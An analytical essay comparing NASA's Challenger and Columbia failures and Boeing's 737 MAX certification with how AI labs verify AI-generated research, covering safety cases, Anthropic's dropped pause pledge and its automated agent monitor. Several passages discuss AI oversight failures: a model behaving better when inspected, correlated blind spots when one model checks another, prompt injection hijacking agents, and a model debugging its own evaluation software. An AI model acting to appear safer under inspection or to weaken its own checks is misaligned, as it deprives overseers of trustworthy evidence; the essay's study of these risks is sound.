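# Where industrial precedents for the erosion of verification fail as analogies for AI labs

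## The analogy and the four differences to be tested

Verification means checking that a product or result is what its producer claims, by some means other than the producer's own confidence. An inspector who measures a weld is verifying it, and so is a programmer who reads a colleague's code before the company ships it. These checks take money and time, and industries under commercial or schedule pressure have often let them decay. Verification erosion is this gradual decay. A company may check fewer items, skip a step when a deadline is near, or keep signing the forms when nobody looks closely any more.

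Writers on AI use the histories of such decay to predict what AI labs (the companies that build the most capable AI systems) will do as they hand more of their own research to AI. The prediction may well be right. But AI labs differ from NASA and power companies in many ways, and some of those differences might be disanalogies, meaning differences that stop the conclusion from applying to AI labs. There are four serious candidates: AI labs have no regulator whose approval they must get, their failures may be silent, the amount of work to check grows with machine output, and AI can do some of the checking.

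### How checking decays

The industrial precedents share a causal chain:

- A check costs time or money that the producer would rather spend on output.
- The benefit of the check is hard to see. A check that finds nothing looks like waste, and a fault that an inspector catches early leaves no accident to point to.
- Skipping one check usually does no harm.
- After enough harmless skips, people treat the skipped state as normal and measure the next cut from there.

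Arithmetic shows why skipping a check is so often harmless. Suppose one item in a hundred has a serious fault, and the check has a detection probability (the chance that it finds a fault that is present) of 80%. Skipping the check on one item then has a 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8% chance of letting through a fault that the check would have caught. After fifty skips in a row, a team still has a 67% chance of having let through no such fault. Going by its own experience, the team would conclude that the check was not worth the trouble. Whether that is right depends on how bad the fault would have been, which the team cannot learn from fifty harmless skips.

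Nobody in this chain has to be careless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the last link normalization of deviance, meaning that an organisation comes to accept repeated departures from its own standard.

### Who applies the precedents to AI

A former spacecraft test engineer made the comparison with the Space Shuttle in *Reflections on safety*, an article published on the OECD's AI policy site 38 years after the shuttle Challenger broke up and killed its crew. The article draws on the findings of the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the accident inquiry. Feynman found that NASA had altered its safety criteria to keep flights on schedule, and that it treated earlier flights with damaged seals as evidence that the seals were safe. Those flights were weak evidence, because even at the programme's final rate of two losses in 135 missions, any twenty flights in a row had about a 74% chance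 of passing without a loss. The engineer sees the same haste and the same incomplete understanding of the product in the race to train general-purpose AI models. The pressure therefore looks similar, but the article gives no example of a lab dropping a check that it used to make.

It also contains a counterexample. The US Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme in 1963, after losing the submarine Thresher, to assure the integrity of submarine hulls, and it has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. (It lost the Scorpion in 1968, but had left that submarine uncertified, partly because of schedule pressure.) So erosion is a tendency that an organisation can hold off for decades if it works hard enough.

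Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to companies that build products on language models. Willison (2025) quoted the core of his essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that companies let a model's output trigger consequential actions, although an attacker can hijack the model with instructions hidden in the text it reads. Usually nothing bad happens, so the companies relax or drop human oversight altogether, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. This matches the third and fourth links of the chain almost word for word, but it concerns the use of AI products more than the checking of AI research. Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, described the same drift in software companies a decade earlier, based on personal anecdotes.

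Other writers want to apply these industries' remedies to AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) borrows the nuclear power rule that an operator with inadequate security stays liable for harm that third parties cause. From aviation, it takes outside validation and the documentation that regulators require throughout the life of flight software. The paper also cites a 1932 American case in which a tugboat operator breached its duty of care by not carrying a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Under that precedent, an industry's habit of skipping a precaution is no defence in court, which bears directly on the last link of the chain.

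People who favour such borrowing disagree about how closely AI should follow the older industries. Kierans and colleagues describe one camp that would apply existing corporate controls to AI with minor adjustments. Another camp has tried hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine learning, and found them useful but in need of being supplemented with continuous monitoring after release. Kierans and colleagues side with a third camp, which picks a different legal instrument for each kind of harm.

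### The dispute over safety cases

The most popular idea borrowed from other industries is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

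Feakins and colleagues support bringing safety cases to AI but think that AI researchers have adopted the name without much of the practice. Engineers begin a safety case at the design stage and continue it until the system is retired. The AI versions are mostly made once the model exists, and rest on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Aerospace engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one step. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. If they are right, some checks at AI labs could be hollow from the start, without any period of decay.

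Khlaaf and Myers West are harsher in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Writing mainly about military uses, they accuse AI developers of redefining terms such as "safety case" until the methods behind them are empty. They also point out that nuclear power had an agreed risk threshold, which AI lacks. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper bound of about one death a year per 10,000 people, and elected representatives and regulators helped decide what risk the public would accept. AI developers set their own thresholds. This matters for verification because a check needs a standard that the product can fail to meet.

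Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety engineering is the right field to borrow from. Safety engineers mostly deal with machines with very many parts that they understand, and their problem is managing the complexity. He describes an AI system as a fairly simple arrangement around a component that nobody understands well, where the danger comes from an adversary, either a person who misuses the model or the model itself. Unlike an aircraft wing, a model may behave better when it is being inspected. Defenders of safety cases answer that if a lab cannot make a convincing case for an opaque and possibly hostile system, everyone should want to know that before the lab deploys it.

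### How to test an analogy

Shlegeris's objection is a good one, but it counts against a remedy, not against the prediction that verification will erode. People in a hurry can skip checks on a hostile system as easily as on an aircraft wing. Lists of differences between AI and some older technology often fail to separate objections to a remedy from objections to a prediction. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and collected the standard complaints about them: AI has uses everywhere while a nuclear weapon is one class of weapon, AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology moves fast and unpredictably. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy never needed close similarity. If a policy that worked for nuclear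 weapons would fail for AI, we can still learn from finding out why.

Testing the analogy fairly therefore means identifying the mechanism that produced the historical result, listing the conditions that mechanism needs, and checking whether each condition holds in the new case. A difference matters only if it removes one of those conditions. Feakins and colleagues lay out the argument for safety cases in much the same way: safety-critical industries have used safety cases, techniques from those industries translate to AI, and so AI developers should use safety cases. If no technique translates, the second premise fails and the conclusion loses its support.

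For verification erosion, the conditions that matter are the links in the causal chain that produces it. AI's generality is a real difference from nuclear weapons and might wreck a treaty modelled on arms control, but it removes none of those links. A check on a general-purpose product still takes time, and skipping it still usually does no harm.

Each further lesson from history needs its own list of conditions, though. "Accidents bring reform" depends on somebody noticing the accident, and "regulators should keep their own experts" depends on there being a regulator. A difference can invalidate one of these lessons without refuting the prediction that verification will erode.

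### How much AI research AI systems now do

The labs' own figures for 2026 show AI doing a large and growing part of the work, under human direction. Anthropic grades its research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company put 26% of that work in August at the level where its model Claude "leads", up from below 1% in February. At this level, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic found full autonomy in none of the work it measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation by mid-August. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure measures how long the agents run, not how much they achieve. Over half of the agents' successes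 on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

Outsiders have checked a little of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the speedup to AI, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building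 AI*, noted that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Readers also cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as the opening of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Outside reviewers can still catch errors, as METR (2026) did in an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, when it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

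### What each difference would change

Aircraft makers answer to a certifying regulator, a public body whose approval a company legally needs before anyone may use its product, and which can withdraw that approval. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and Kierans and colleagues describe verification as resting largely with the companies and the evaluators they hire. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of the largest models, but these are weaker than a requirement to win approval first. No link in the chain of erosion needs a regulator, so if AI companies do lack a certifying one, the prediction still holds and probably gets stronger. The historical advice to regulators, for instance on how much checking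 they may delegate to the manufacturer, would not apply. The power to order a halt would also have to come from somewhere else.

A silent failure is one that no crash, injury or other event reveals. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch while schools across the country watched, but a flawed experiment inside an AI lab may just become the basis for the next one. Fluent prose makes this worse, because a language model's wrong answers look just like its right ones to a casual reader. Stanford Law School's *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice’s Broom* raises this problem with the example of a medical chatbot. If AI failures are often silent, even skipped checks that do harm will look harmless, and erosion can continue for much longer than it did at NASA. The lesson that disasters eventually restore the checks would then not apply, because it depends on failures being visible.

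The growth of the checking load is a different sort of problem because it can erode verification without anybody deciding to skip a check. If people can review a fixed number of items and output rises eightfold, the share they review falls to an eighth of what it was, however conscientious they are. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, Mint reported, and human code review has already become the constraint on its engineering, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If this difference holds up, the usual advice to resist pressure and keep to the old standard would be too weak, because a lab could keep its reviewers as busy as before and still verify a smaller share of its output every month.

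AI's ability to do some of the checking is the only one of the four differences that could break the chain, because it reduces the effort a check takes. A busy team has little reason to skip a check that takes almost no effort. Anthropic says that an automated monitor examines every agent action before execution. In August the monitor made more than a billion decisions, a volume no human team could cover, and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

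Coverage does not guarantee detection, however. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both; if they have the same blind spots, 10% do, and the second checker adds nothing. Correlated errors, which two checkers tend to make on the same items, are an obvious worry when one AI model checks the work of another, or of a copy of itself. Anthropic's counts of blocked actions cannot show whether this is happening, because they leave out the harmful actions that the monitor let through.

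## The Space Shuttle: an agency that certified its own flights

The Space Shuttle, the precedent that writers on AI cite most, had no certifying regulator. NASA oversaw the design, ran the flights and decided for itself when a Shuttle was fit to launch. The objection that AI labs, unlike older industries, have no certifying regulator therefore does not apply to the Shuttle. Most of the evidence about how NASA's self-certification went wrong comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, and from Diane Vaughan's later book *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

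### The seal and its standard

Each of the Shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments, and putty kept the burning gas away from them. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected no hot gas to touch the rings. A written NASA rule from 1977 also required most Shuttle systems to be fail-safe, meaning that the crew could still end the mission successfully after one failure. So the original standard was an undamaged ring with a working backup.

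In a 1977 test, Thiokol pressurised a booster case with water and found that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed, which weakened the seal made by its O-rings. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". His branch chief sent two memos to his superiors, and the Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered. NASA settled for larger O-rings and thicker shims, and the Shuttle began flying in 1981.

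| Date | What engineers found | What NASA did next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Waived the fail-safe rule in March 1983 |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches |
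| January 1985 | Hot gas past the primary ring on the coldest flight so far, at 53°F | Accepted the risk for the next flight |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint that never sealed, with 0.171 inches of erosion, and damage to its backup | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

At NASA, a launch constraint was a problem serious enough to stop launches until somebody resolved it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, both imposed and waived this one. The officials above him did not know it existed.

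NASA issued the 1983 waiver a week before the sixth flight. Two NASA managers told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this. Managers continued to believe that the joint had a backup in all but the worst cases. Five weeks after the accident, Marshall's tracking system still listed the joint as having a backup.

In 1984 the standard became numerical. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in the laboratory a ring with a 0.095-inch cut still sealed. The margin was therefore about 5%, on a part that was not meant to erode at all. In April 1985 a nozzle ring lost almost twice the calculated maximum. Mulloy said that a weak leak check had failed to reveal a ring that could never have sealed, so the calculation did not apply. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested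 to him that the result also made the analysis of the other joints suspect.

The leak check itself damaged the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Technicians forced air between the two rings to confirm that they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hide a leak, so NASA raised the pressure, but this blew holes in the putty that could later let hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with nozzle joint damage rose from 12% to 56% after the first pressure increase and to 88% after the second. Thiokol and NASA knew about the holes and accepted them because they wanted to be sure that the joint passed its test.

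NASA examined the O-rings after almost every flight and ran extra tests on them, but the standard that the results had to meet weakened over time. Skipped checks therefore explain only part of the O-ring failure.

### Vaughan's cycle

Vaughan described these years as a repeating cycle of five steps: a sign of danger, an official act acknowledging it, a review of the evidence, an official act accepting the risk, and a launch. Reviewers used the result of each cycle as the baseline for the next. Once NASA had accepted some erosion, they treated further erosion as within experience and passed it because it resembled earlier damage. At a hearing, Mulloy agreed that the amount of damage he would accept for flight had risen as the damage increased.

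Some of this is ordinary learning, since engineers ought to revise a prediction when a test contradicts it. But nobody compared the revised figure with the 1977 requirement, and through a series of small, documented adjustments NASA went from allowing no gas to touch the ring to accepting burns nearly a tenth of an inch deep.

Vaughan and the Commission disagree about how to judge the people involved. The Commission concluded that the waivers came at the expense of flight safety. Vaughan began by looking for misconduct and closely studied three apparent rule violations, but found that they were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). The two views are compatible, and together they give a lab reason to doubt that its written procedures will protect it. An organisation can follow its procedures exactly and still drift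 into unsafe practice if the people who want to launch also decide on the exceptions.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers argued in a teleconference that cold rubber would seal more slowly, and recommended against launching below 53°F. They took that limit from the coldest previous flight, which also had the worst gas leak, so even the engineers trying to stop the launch were by then basing their case on damage NASA had already accepted.

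The Commission reconstructed the rest of the evening from testimony. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted thirty minutes. Its senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay, remembered nobody outside management speaking in favour of launching. Four managers then reversed the recommendation.

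In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready. This time, Lund later said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." As Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly, this was nearly impossible. When Challenger launched, five of the joints in question held and one failed, so even a perfect forecaster could not have proved that the seals in general would fail.

Better evidence was available that night. The managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had shown damage and saw no pattern. They would have seen one if they had included the undamaged flights, because damage had occurred on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had done this analysis. The four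 most senior launch officials the Commission questioned had not heard of Thiokol's objection.

### Safety staff under the people they checked

NASA's safety, reliability and quality staff were responsible for catching such a trend. Nobody had invited them to the teleconference, and the Commission heard many hours of testimony before realising that no witness had mentioned them. NASA's Chief Engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on Shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. After NASA declared the Shuttle "operational" in 1982, Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the flight rate rose. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center proposed a change that ended the reporting of most booster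 problems to the programme's managers there.

The Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office in July 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that its head did not get that authority and that safety staff at the space centres still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. The report followed the loss of a second Shuttle, Columbia, and its crew in February 2003, after insulating foam struck the Shuttle's wing during launch.

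The foam had a history much like that of the O-rings. The design rules did not allow the fuel tank to shed foam, yet it did so on most missions, and the Board recorded debris damage to the Shuttle on every flight. Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia* quotes the Board's description of how each successful landing made the shedding look more inevitable and less dangerous. This strongly supports Vaughan's account but is not fully independent of it, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume.

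The Board's findings about the safety organisation do not depend on Vaughan's theory. NASA had told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the investigators found that this was not true in practice. A 1996 contract had moved much of the safety work to a private company and removed tens of thousands of government inspection points. In 1999 a review team warned that the programme was using past success to justify more risk. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could withhold its approval.

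The Board thought the third key imperfect but wanted something with similar force, an independent technical authority. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, explained in an interview reported by Warwick that "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to the intended duties that Spaceflight Now reproduced, the authority alone would grant waivers of technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which mattered because the booster office had never logged O-ring erosion as one. It would verify launch readiness independently, and headquarters would fund it directly.

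NASA gave the role to its Chief Engineer and later divided it among several officials outside the programmes' chain of command. In 2006, the Chief Engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the Shuttle Discovery until engineers had fixed another foam problem. NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the Shuttle, and Discovery landed safely. The reform had brought the disagreement to the top of the agency, which Boisjoly had been unable to do in 1986, but it had not given the objectors the power to stop a launch.

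### Does the missing regulator matter?

Before each flight, Thiokol and the other contractors certified their hardware in writing. NASA's project managers and then the programme manager endorsed it, and an associate administrator chaired the final review. Everyone in that chain worked for an organisation that wanted to fly. The closest thing to an outsider was the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel had at most nine members, four of whom could come from NASA. It could study and advise but not stop a launch, and the Commission found no sign that it had ever looked at the booster joint.

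The absence of a regulator at AI labs makes this precedent fit better. An AI lab that designs a model, tests it and approves its release is in much the same position as NASA in 1986. The remedies also apply to AI labs unusually well, because the Commission and the Board wrote them for an organisation that approves its own work.

NASA answered to the public in ways that a private lab does not. After Challenger, a presidential commission questioned managers in open hearings and published their memos, and the Shuttle stayed on the ground for more than two and a half years. An aviation regulator can ground a fleet against the manufacturer's wishes. The AI labs that paused some of their work in 2026 made that decision themselves and could choose when to resume.

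### What NASA could measure

A larger difference is the evidence NASA had. To save money, Thiokol designed the booster cases for up to 20 uses. NASA therefore recovered the boosters from the sea after each flight, losing those from only one flight before 1986, and engineers took them apart. This meant NASA knew the depth of O-ring damage to a thousandth of an inch and could compare it with the temperature and leak-check pressure for that flight. Laboratory tests on deliberately cut rings also gave NASA a rough idea of how much damage a ring could take.

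AI labs have some comparable evidence, and far more of it. They can store records of what their agents did, keep old versions of a model and rerun them on the same task, which NASA could never do with a launch. But they have no equivalent of erosion depth. Anthropic, for example, publishes a count of blocked actions, but the count comes with no tested limit beyond which the system fails. NASA also did not face the problem Shlegeris raised, of a component that behaves better when it is inspected.

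The software used to evaluate an AI model may also be compromised. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay that applies the Challenger history to Anthropic, cites a disclosure in the company's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, Anthropic had used the model to debug the software that was evaluating it, which the company described as a potential risk. The essay also claims, without giving evidence, that nobody independently verified the affected software. The nearest parallel at NASA is the leak check that damaged the seal, although engineers could see the holes it left in the putty.

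This difference makes the AI case worse. NASA got its warning with almost no extra work, as a by-product of reusing the boosters, whereas a lab has to do extra work to get a comparable signal and then establish what it means. Even good measurements are not enough if nobody puts them together. Nobody had assembled the O-ring data, although Marshall's head of reliability said afterwards that it "just jumps off the page" once somebody does.

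### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most useful lesson for AI labs is that an organisation should set its standard in advance and have people who are not responsible for the schedule enforce it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, attempted the first part. Like the fail-safe rule, it was a commitment made before the pressure came. It tied levels of model capability to the safeguards each level would require, and Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were not ready.

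Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company argues that if one developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the less careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. In place of the pledge, the new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

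The essay on Apollo is also critical. It says the roadmap's most concrete near-term security commitment is to choose one to three "moonshot" research projects. It also accuses Anthropic of missing an earlier promise to define the safeguards for its fourth safety level before training models that needed the third. If so, the standard was slipping before the rewrite. The essay describes this as normalization of deviance, in which each release that causes no catastrophe becomes an excuse for less thorough evaluation of the next. It calls for an independent body with the power to halt development.

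It models that body on Apollo, but overstates Apollo's record when it claims that NASA skipped no step and built independent verification into the structure. The Board described NASA's safety work in the mid-1960s as a loose federation run by contractors and project offices, and the offices created after the 1967 fire still got their money from the programmes they oversaw. NASA also sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before it had flown astronauts in the lunar module, because the module was late. The Navy's submarine programme is a better example of a standard that held.

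Normalization of deviance only partly describes Anthropic's rewrite of its rule. NASA's managers raised their limits a little at a time because earlier flights had gone well, and they hardly noticed how much the limits had changed in total. Anthropic changed its rule in one step and did so openly, so anyone can compare the old text with the new. Its stated reason was competition, not a good safety record. Vaughan's cycle better fits the essay's other complaint, that evaluation has become thinner from release to release, but the essay does not show that harmless releases caused this.

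The Shuttle analogy applies more directly to the question of who protects the standard. Anthropic wrote the pledge, judged whether it was still sensible and removed it, and under the new policy it also judges whether its lead is significant. This is very close to the Shuttle programme deciding its own safety margins. Requiring an outsider's approval could at least have made the company persuade somebody with no stake in the next model.

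An independent authority inside an AI lab would have had a harder case to judge than any that NASA's technical authority faced. NASA lost money and prestige when it grounded the Shuttle, but no one else launched astronauts on worse seals as a result. Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge depends on what other companies do, and any of them can give the same reason, so every lab can decline to stop because the others have not. An independent authority could refuse its own lab a waiver, but it could not make rival labs stop.

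## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that delegated the checking

Unlike NASA, Boeing needs a regulator, the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to certify that its aircraft designs are fit to fly. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the checking, an arrangement known as delegated certification. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The MAX is therefore a good test of how much AI labs lose by having no certifying regulator.

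### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

The FAA and the manufacturer first agree on which safety rules apply to a new design. The manufacturer then writes certification plans, which explain how it will show that the design meets each rule, and carries out the tests and analyses. Someone with the FAA's authority must find that the design complies with each rule before the FAA issues a type certificate. Every aircraft built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

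The MAX was the twelfth derivative of a 1967 design, so Boeing needed only an amended type certificate. This requires the manufacturer to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect, and some of these parts may meet older rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that this approach worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their combined effect on the aircraft.

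American law lets the FAA delegate findings to qualified private individuals. For Boeing's aircraft, these were Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, who were supposed to represent the FAA. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, because the manufacturer employs many of the people who understand the aircraft best. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers who had to cover five families of airliner and also make the findings that the FAA had not delegated.

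At the start of the MAX project, the FAA delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans to Boeing. It delegated more as the project went on, including safety documents about the software that contributed to both crashes.

The panel did not think extensive delegation was unsafe in itself, as long as the regulator stayed involved. The wider record supports this, since the MAX was a failure in a system that usually worked. Over five years, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than ten years.

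### MCAS changes after its first description

The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilot. Boeing first designed it for sharp turns at high speed.

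The most detailed history of the MCAS decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it and judged Boeing and the FAA harshly, but they drew on Boeing's emails and on interviews with the managers involved.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing's design assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, a figure from FAA guidance for test flights. In that time MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees, at 0.27 degrees a second, which a pilot was supposed to overcome easily. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the four-second figure.

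Boeing recorded the simulator result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House investigators found no evidence that it told the FAA, and Boeing replied that no rule required it to.

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

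In March 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall, two senior managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more dangerous by giving it more authority to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two actions.

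Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the redesign. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers who approved it, later told investigators that he had not known about the ten-second test. He also had not known that MCAS could activate repeatedly or that it relied on a single sensor.

That sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two of them, but MCAS used only one at a time. An authorised representative asked in 2015 whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative again raised the problem of faulty readings. Colleagues discounted the concern, and the FAA did not hear about it. In both crashes a faulty reading set off MCAS repeatedly, more than twenty times on the Indonesian flight.

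Boeing considered malfunctions of MCAS in its safety analysis and classed one type as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of the malfunction by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. The probability of the malfunction itself could therefore be as high as one in ten thousand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that this was not standard practice, and that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights. Both accidents began in ordinary flight soon after take-off.

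### What the FAA knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but its engineers could not get a clear picture of how the system worked from Boeing's documents. Boeing had spread the description across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and different groups at the FAA received different pieces. Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It had the benefit of hindsight, but its members knew certification well, and some of them worked for the FAA.

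In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that it had still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Vaughan found something similar at NASA, but the managers there knew about the damaged seals and accepted them, whereas many of the people at the FAA who could have objected did not know what they were approving.

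Verification can also erode without anybody getting used to a danger. A company can check one version of a product, change it, and treat the old check as if it covered the new version. An AI lab that evaluates one version of a model and releases a later one could make the same mistake, with or without a regulator.

### Pressure on the people doing the checking

Boeing also cut some checks outright. In 2012, to save money, it removed 2,000 hours of regression testing on the MAX's electronics, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before. It considered cutting another 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of simulator work. It is hard to say whether the regression testing would have exposed the problem with MCAS, but the decision to cut it matches the first link in the chain of erosion.

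In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Company procedure also discouraged them from going to the FAA, because they first had to try to resolve any difficulty inside Boeing's delegated organisation. They could contact the FAA directly only to clarify a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to submit a summary of the conversation. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and none reported it to the FAA.

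Fear does not explain all of this. One representative agreed with the plan to play down MCAS in 2013, and another agreed in 2017 to postpone the repair of a cockpit alert. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also accepted that some of the representatives' failures to pass on information broke no FAA rule. Protecting people who speak up does little to get information from those who agree with their employer or have no duty to report what they know.

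The FAA's own employees reported similar problems, even though Boeing did not pay their salaries. In a draft survey from 2020, 43% of respondents believed that the agency delegated too much certification work, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees do not report safety issues. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, for example over lightning protection on the 787. Moving the checkers to a separate organisation would therefore not have been enough, because the manufacturer could influence that organisation's managers too.

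### Halting the fleet

The FAA was slow to ground the MAX even after the first crash. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own, but it let the aircraft keep flying. This followed the agency's usual process for assessing risk after an accident, according to a later inspector general's report described by HSToday. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. Having several regulators helped because others could act before the manufacturer's home regulator was ready to.

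The grounding in the United States lasted about twenty months. In its review, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on one sensor and the repeated activation of MCAS as the first two safety issues. Boeing had to correct both before the MAX could fly again. The revised software compares the two sensors and does not keep activating on the same false reading. Pilots also had to do the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

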